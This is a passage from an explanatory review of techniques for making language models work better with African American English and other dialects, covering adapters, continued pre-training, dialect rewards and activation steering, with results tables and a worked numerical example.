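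RoBERTa and BERT read whole sentences and do not write replies. Srirag, Joshi and Eisenstein (2025), in *Predicting the Target Word of Game-playing Conversations using a Low-Rank Dialect Adapter*, extended the idea to the type of model behind chatbots. They used recorded conversations from a game in which one player describes a word and the other guesses it, and had the model name the word. One adapter learned the game. Another learned to represent conversations about the same word similarly when the speakers used different dialects. Together they narrowed the accuracy gap with American English to 25% in one of two comparisons and 4.5% in the other. The result is more convincing than one on rule-made text because the conversations were real, but guessing a word is a narrow task.

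### When the dialect is mixed or unknown

To use an adapter for AAE, a system has to detect that the user is writing in AAE. Programs that identify dialects make many mistakes, even when distinguishing well-documented kinds of English, and people mix features from several dialects or use more dialect features with friends than with a landlord. A system that misidentified the dialect might process a message with rules that do not apply to it.

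In *DADA*, Liu, Held and Yang (2023) avoided the problem by making adapters for grammatical features instead of dialects. They trained nearly 200, each on text that Multi-VALUE had changed with a single rule. One handles negative concord, as in "He don't have no camera". A further set of parameters, the fusion layer, compares the model's internal state with each adapter's output and uses the results to take a weighted average of the outputs. A sentence with negative concord and a missing "is" can draw on two adapters at once. For SAE, the fusion layer can use a "null" adapter, which changes nothing.

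The team tested this on RoBERTa with a task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Method | AAE | SAE | Added parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 83.95 | 86.57 | none |
| One adapter trained on all dialects | 84.66 | 86.73 | 1.5 million |
| Feature adapters (DADA) | 85.50 | 87.16 | 192 million |
| Adapter for AAE, with the dialect known | 86.26 | 86.57 | 1.5 million per dialect |

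The feature adapters beat the single shared adapter by less than a point on AAE, and they contain more parameters than RoBERTa's 125 million. A correctly chosen AAE adapter did better than both, so the feature adapters are most attractive when a system cannot identify the dialect. Liu and colleagues found that the fusion layers tended to give more weight to the matching adapter, but only weakly and only in the model's lowest layers.

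For comparison, they also tried a simpler approach, telling GPT-3.5 in the prompt that it was a native speaker of the dialect. Its average score on AAE tasks fell from 68.35 to 59.02.

Later methods try other ways to avoid having to choose an adapter. *Task-Agnostic Low-Rank Adapters for Unseen English Dialects* (2023) adapted a model to dialects absent from its training, with average gains of 1.7% for AAE and 0.8% for Nigerian English. *Improving Dialect Robustness in Large Language Models via LoRA and Mixture-of-Experts* (Maheshwari, Rajpoot and colleagues, 2026) presents DialectFusion, which trains a separate LoRA adapter for each dialect and then merges them into one. In speech recognition, *Mixture of LoRA Experts for Low-Resourced Multi-Accent Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) combines adapters for different accents. This method works without information about a speaker's accent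 but does better with it, much as the adapters for AAE did.

### Updating a model as language and norms change

Ziems and colleagues point out that dialects change, so training text for them goes out of date. Feature adapters make small updates fairly easy. When a new construction spreads, a developer can write a rule for it, train one more adapter and retrain the fusion layer. This works for grammar, but it would not help with a word such as "queer", whose acceptability changes while its form stays the same.

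The more general way to update a model is to continue its pre-training on newer or more varied text, which can damage other abilities. After Painter and colleagues trained three open models on English from 18 places, all three did worse on a set of difficult reasoning problems. Qwen3's score fell from 70.0% to 55.9%, Gemma 3's from 48.7% to 41.0% and Llama 3.1's from 46.5% to 45.4%. Later training had inconsistent effects on the same problems. Preference training raised Qwen3's score to 74.2%, higher than before the update, while another form of reward training cut Llama's from 45.6% to 30.7%. The researchers do not know why Qwen3 improved. Developers who update a model's language therefore have to retest its other abilities.

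The same study shows how hard it is to specify good dialect in a reward. Painter and colleagues trained versions of each model to write Australian, Indian or Northern British English. The reward was:

R = 0.8 × dialect score + 0.1 × meaning score 1 + 0.1 × meaning score 2

A classifier scored dialect by estimating how likely the text was to contain each feature of the target variety. The meaning scores came from comparing the text with a reference answer. One result for Indian English was "I am understanding that being late can be frustrating".

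Two speakers of each variety compared Llama's answers without knowing which version had produced them. Leaving out ties, they judged the version fine-tuned on rule-made dialect text more dialectal than an ordinary one 84% of the time for Indian English and 87% for Northern British English, but only 48% for Australian English. Further training on the reward brought no consistent improvement. When judges compared three training methods, they found the answers from the method with the highest density of dialect features the least dialectal. A model can therefore use more of these features without sounding more like a speaker, and a user may take the result as mockery. Painter and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may introduce stereotyped patterns.

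Researchers can also edit a few of a model's parameters to change its answer to a particular question, such as who the prime minister is. A norm is harder to edit because it affects answers to many requests that never mention it. Once employers accept remote work, for instance, advice about interviews, contracts and where to live should all change. None of these studies updated a model to reflect a changed norm and checked whether its advice changed to match. In the closest evidence, Dierking and colleagues' one-sided training made models much harder to steer toward the other side of a value, at least in multiple-choice answers. Updating a model to a new norm could similarly make it harder to update the model again or to make an exception for one user.

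### How models continue a sentence in AAE

Activation steering changes a model's internal activations but not its parameters. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, Huan Wu, Ali Emami and colleagues first measured how strongly models prefer Standard American English, then applied steering to African American English.

The researchers started with 17,479 real tweets in AAE. They used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to translate each tweet into SAE, then had the SAE version translated back into AAE, producing sets of three texts. Three native AAE speakers on the research team checked 2,000 of these sets and agreed 83% of the time that the translation kept the meaning. The back-translation serves as a control. If a model treats the original tweet and the back-translation alike but the SAE version differently, dialect is a more likely explanation than translation errors.

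In the first test, six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters labeled each text as positive, neutral or negative. Gemma 3 gave the AAE and SAE versions the same label 84.9% of the time, and Llama 3.1 only 46.8%. The researchers then kept only natural-sounding tweets on which a model had given both AAE versions the same label. The figures rose slightly, to 86.6% and 52.5%, and the researchers conclude that dialect causes most of the disagreement.

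That conclusion is safer for Gemma than for Llama. A model that picked one of the three labels at random would give both texts in a pair the same label a third of the time by either measure, even though dialect had no effect on it. Llama gave all three versions the same label only 27.8% of the time, so much of its disagreement may be inconsistency unrelated to dialect. A small sentiment classifier gave the same label to 81% of the AAE and SAE pairs.

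The second test examined how models continue a sentence. The researchers cut the AAE and SAE versions of a tweet at the same point. After "I was finna call you later," for example, a model might have to choose between "but I hadda finish my homework first" and "but I had to finish my homework first". After AAE, the SAE continuation was on average easier for all six models to predict. When they had to choose, four of the six usually chose SAE, including Phi-3 (69.6% of the time) and Phi-4 (59.9%). DeepSeek-R1 split its choices evenly, and Gemma 3 chose AAE 63.4% of the time.

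The multiple-choice results depend on where each sentence is cut. When the cut was in the middle, Phi-4 chose AAE 60.1% of the time, up from 40.1%. Wu and colleagues explain that the two versions then no longer line up, so the model may reject the SAE continuation because it repeats or skips a word. A measure based on log probabilities hardly changed with the cut and showed a preference for SAE in every model. Some of that preference would be expected of any good predictor, because AAE has no standard spelling and a phrase's probability is split among several written forms.

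Negative concord, as in "ain't nobody", triggered the strongest preference for SAE in all six models. Markers before the verb had a fairly strong effect, and markers such as habitual "be" had a weaker one. In the matched-guise experiments, however, habitual "be" evoked the strongest stereotypes. The features that make a model switch to SAE evidently differ from those that make it associate the speaker with "lazy", so reducing one reaction may not reduce the other.

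### Adding a dialect direction

As a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. Wu and colleagues looked for the direction in which these states differ between AAE and SAE, and then pushed the model along it:

1. For each of 7,000 pairs of contexts, they recorded the hidden state at the last token of the AAE version and of the SAE version.
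2. They averaged the differences at each layer and scaled the result to a length of 1. This is the layer's dialect direction, v.
3. To choose the layers, they took 1,200 other sentences and added random noise to the tokens that carried an AAE feature. They then restored the original hidden states one layer at a time and measured how much of the model's original behavior returned.
4. They kept the four layers with the largest effects and gave each a weight w in proportion to its effect.
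5. While the model ran, they added the direction to the hidden state h at those layers.

In its simplest form, the last step is:

h′ = h + βwv

Here β sets the strength of the push. The researchers chose its value for each model using 1,000 further pairs and tested the result on another 2,000.

Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose there are only two pairs of contexts, with these invented states:

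| Pair | State after AAE | State after SAE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 3) | (1, 1) | (3, 2) |
| 2 | (5, 6) | (2, 0) | (3, 6) |

The average difference is (3, 4). Its length is 5, so the dialect direction is (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the model produces "hadda" rather than "had to" with probability σ(1.5h₂ − h₁), where σ again turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A new AAE context produces the state (2, 1), so the probability of "hadda" is σ(−0.5), or 38%. Adding the direction once, with βw equal to 1, moves the state to (2.6, 1.8) and raises the probability to σ(0.1), or 52%, so the AAE form is now more likely than "had to".

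If an SAE context produces the state (2, −1), the same push raises the probability of "hadda" only from 3% to 5%. Steering can therefore change which option is most likely when the probabilities are close, but not when one option is far ahead.

### What steering changed

The real models behaved similarly. The table shows how often each chose the continuation in the same dialect as the context. The prompt with examples contained four solved cases, and the LoRA adapter was trained on continuations in the matching dialect.

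| Model | AAE: unchanged | AAE: examples in prompt | AAE: LoRA adapter | AAE: steering | SAE: unchanged | SAE: steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 39.3% | 44.8% | 45.1% | 58.3% | 89.1% | 88.7% |
| Phi-3 | 32.6% | 42.5% | 42.7% | 56.9% | 79.7% | 78.2% |
| Mistral | 29.5% | 36.3% | 41.6% | 50.1% | 88.6% | 88.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.8% | 51.6% | 50.9% | 66.2% | 75.5% | 72.6% |
| Gemma 3 | 42.9% | 48.4% | 51.8% | 61.0% | 82.9% | 83.3% |
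| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.3% | 48.1% | 53.7% | 65.4% | 88.6% | 87.7% |

Steering raised AAE-matched choices by 18 to 24 percentage points and changed SAE-matched choices by less than 3. The AAE gain in this table is about 2.5 to 3.5 times that from the prompt with examples, so the abstract's figure of 5 to 20 times the effect of prompting is too high. Gemma started at 42.9%, far below the 63.4% it scored in the audit, which used different sentences. The individual percentages are therefore less reliable than the finding that all six models improved.

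The side effects were mostly small at the chosen strengths. Perplexity on SAE rose by less than 5% in five models but by 19.4% in Phi-3. Scores on samples of general-knowledge and math questions changed by at most 2.5 points. Stronger steering harmed some models. At the highest setting, Phi-4's SAE-matched choices fell from 89% to 68% on the validation pairs.

The choice of layers mattered less than one might expect, given how elaborate the selection method was. Steering four random layers achieved roughly 30% to 70% of the reduction in SAE preference that came from steering the selected layers, depending on the model.

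The most persuasive evidence comes from people. The three AAE speakers read 200 AAE contexts, each with one continuation written by a steered model and one by the unchanged model, in random order and without labels:

| Judgment | Steered | Unchanged | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better match for the writer's dialect | 73.0% | 9.8% | 17.2% |
| More natural | 63.3% | 10.6% | 26.1% |
| AAE sounds exaggerated | 5.1% | 35.2% | – |

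The last row matters because a crude push toward AAE could easily have produced caricature. Surprisingly, the unchanged models sounded exaggerated much more often, even though they lean toward SAE, and the paper does not explain why. The raters belonged to the research team, but they did not know which texts came from the unchanged models. None of the raters came from the South, and all the contexts were tweets, so the result may not hold for other speakers or other kinds of writing, such as letters.

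Steering left much of the bias in place. The steered models still chose SAE after AAE between a third and a half of the time, and their preference for SAE, measured by log probabilities, fell by only 7% to 21%. Agreement between the sentiment labels for the two dialects improved by 0.04 to 0.14 but never exceeded 0.86, so the best models still labeled about one pair in seven differently.

Matching a user's dialect is not always an improvement, since many AAE speakers want standard English from a chatbot. Wu and colleagues tested something closer to text messaging, where speakers were more open to adaptation. A natural use would be a phone keyboard that stopped changing "hadda" to "had to". Steering requires access to a model's hidden states, so outsiders cannot steer most commercial chatbots.

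A better match also does not mean that the model has stopped making prejudiced judgments. It could continue a tenant's message in perfect AAE and still rank her below a tenant who writes in SAE. Steering might make this bias worse, because the dialect direction averages everything that differs between a model's states after AAE and after SAE, which may include unfavorable associations with the speaker as well as grammar. Researchers would have to repeat the matched-guise probe on steered models to find out.

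Earlier attempts to reduce prejudice directly, by fine-tuning for equal scores and by preference training on AAE text, had little success. The results in the table below concern accuracy, predicted words or the sound of the output, not how a model judges a speaker.

| Method | What it changes | What it needs | What researchers have shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors for time and place (Kulkarni and colleagues) | Parameters, and one extra input | Text labeled with its place or date | Better guesses about a writer's state and local team |
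| Rule-made dialect text (Ziems and colleagues) | All parameters | Grammatical rules and an existing training set | Score on rule-made AAE up from 76.6 to 81.1 |
| Adapter for one dialect (Held and colleagues) | 895,000 added parameters | 1,000 sentence pairs, and knowledge of the user's dialect | AAE average up 2.8 points, mostly from one task |
| Adapters for single features (Liu and colleagues) | 192 million added parameters | A rule for each feature | AAE accuracy up 1.6 points without identifying the dialect |
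| More pre-training on varied English (Painter and colleagues) | All parameters | 20 million tokens of real text | Smaller gap between SAE and AAE, with losses in other abilities |
| Activation steering (Wu and colleagues) | Hidden states in four layers | 7,000 sentence pairs and access to the hidden states | AAE-matched choices up 18 to 24 points |
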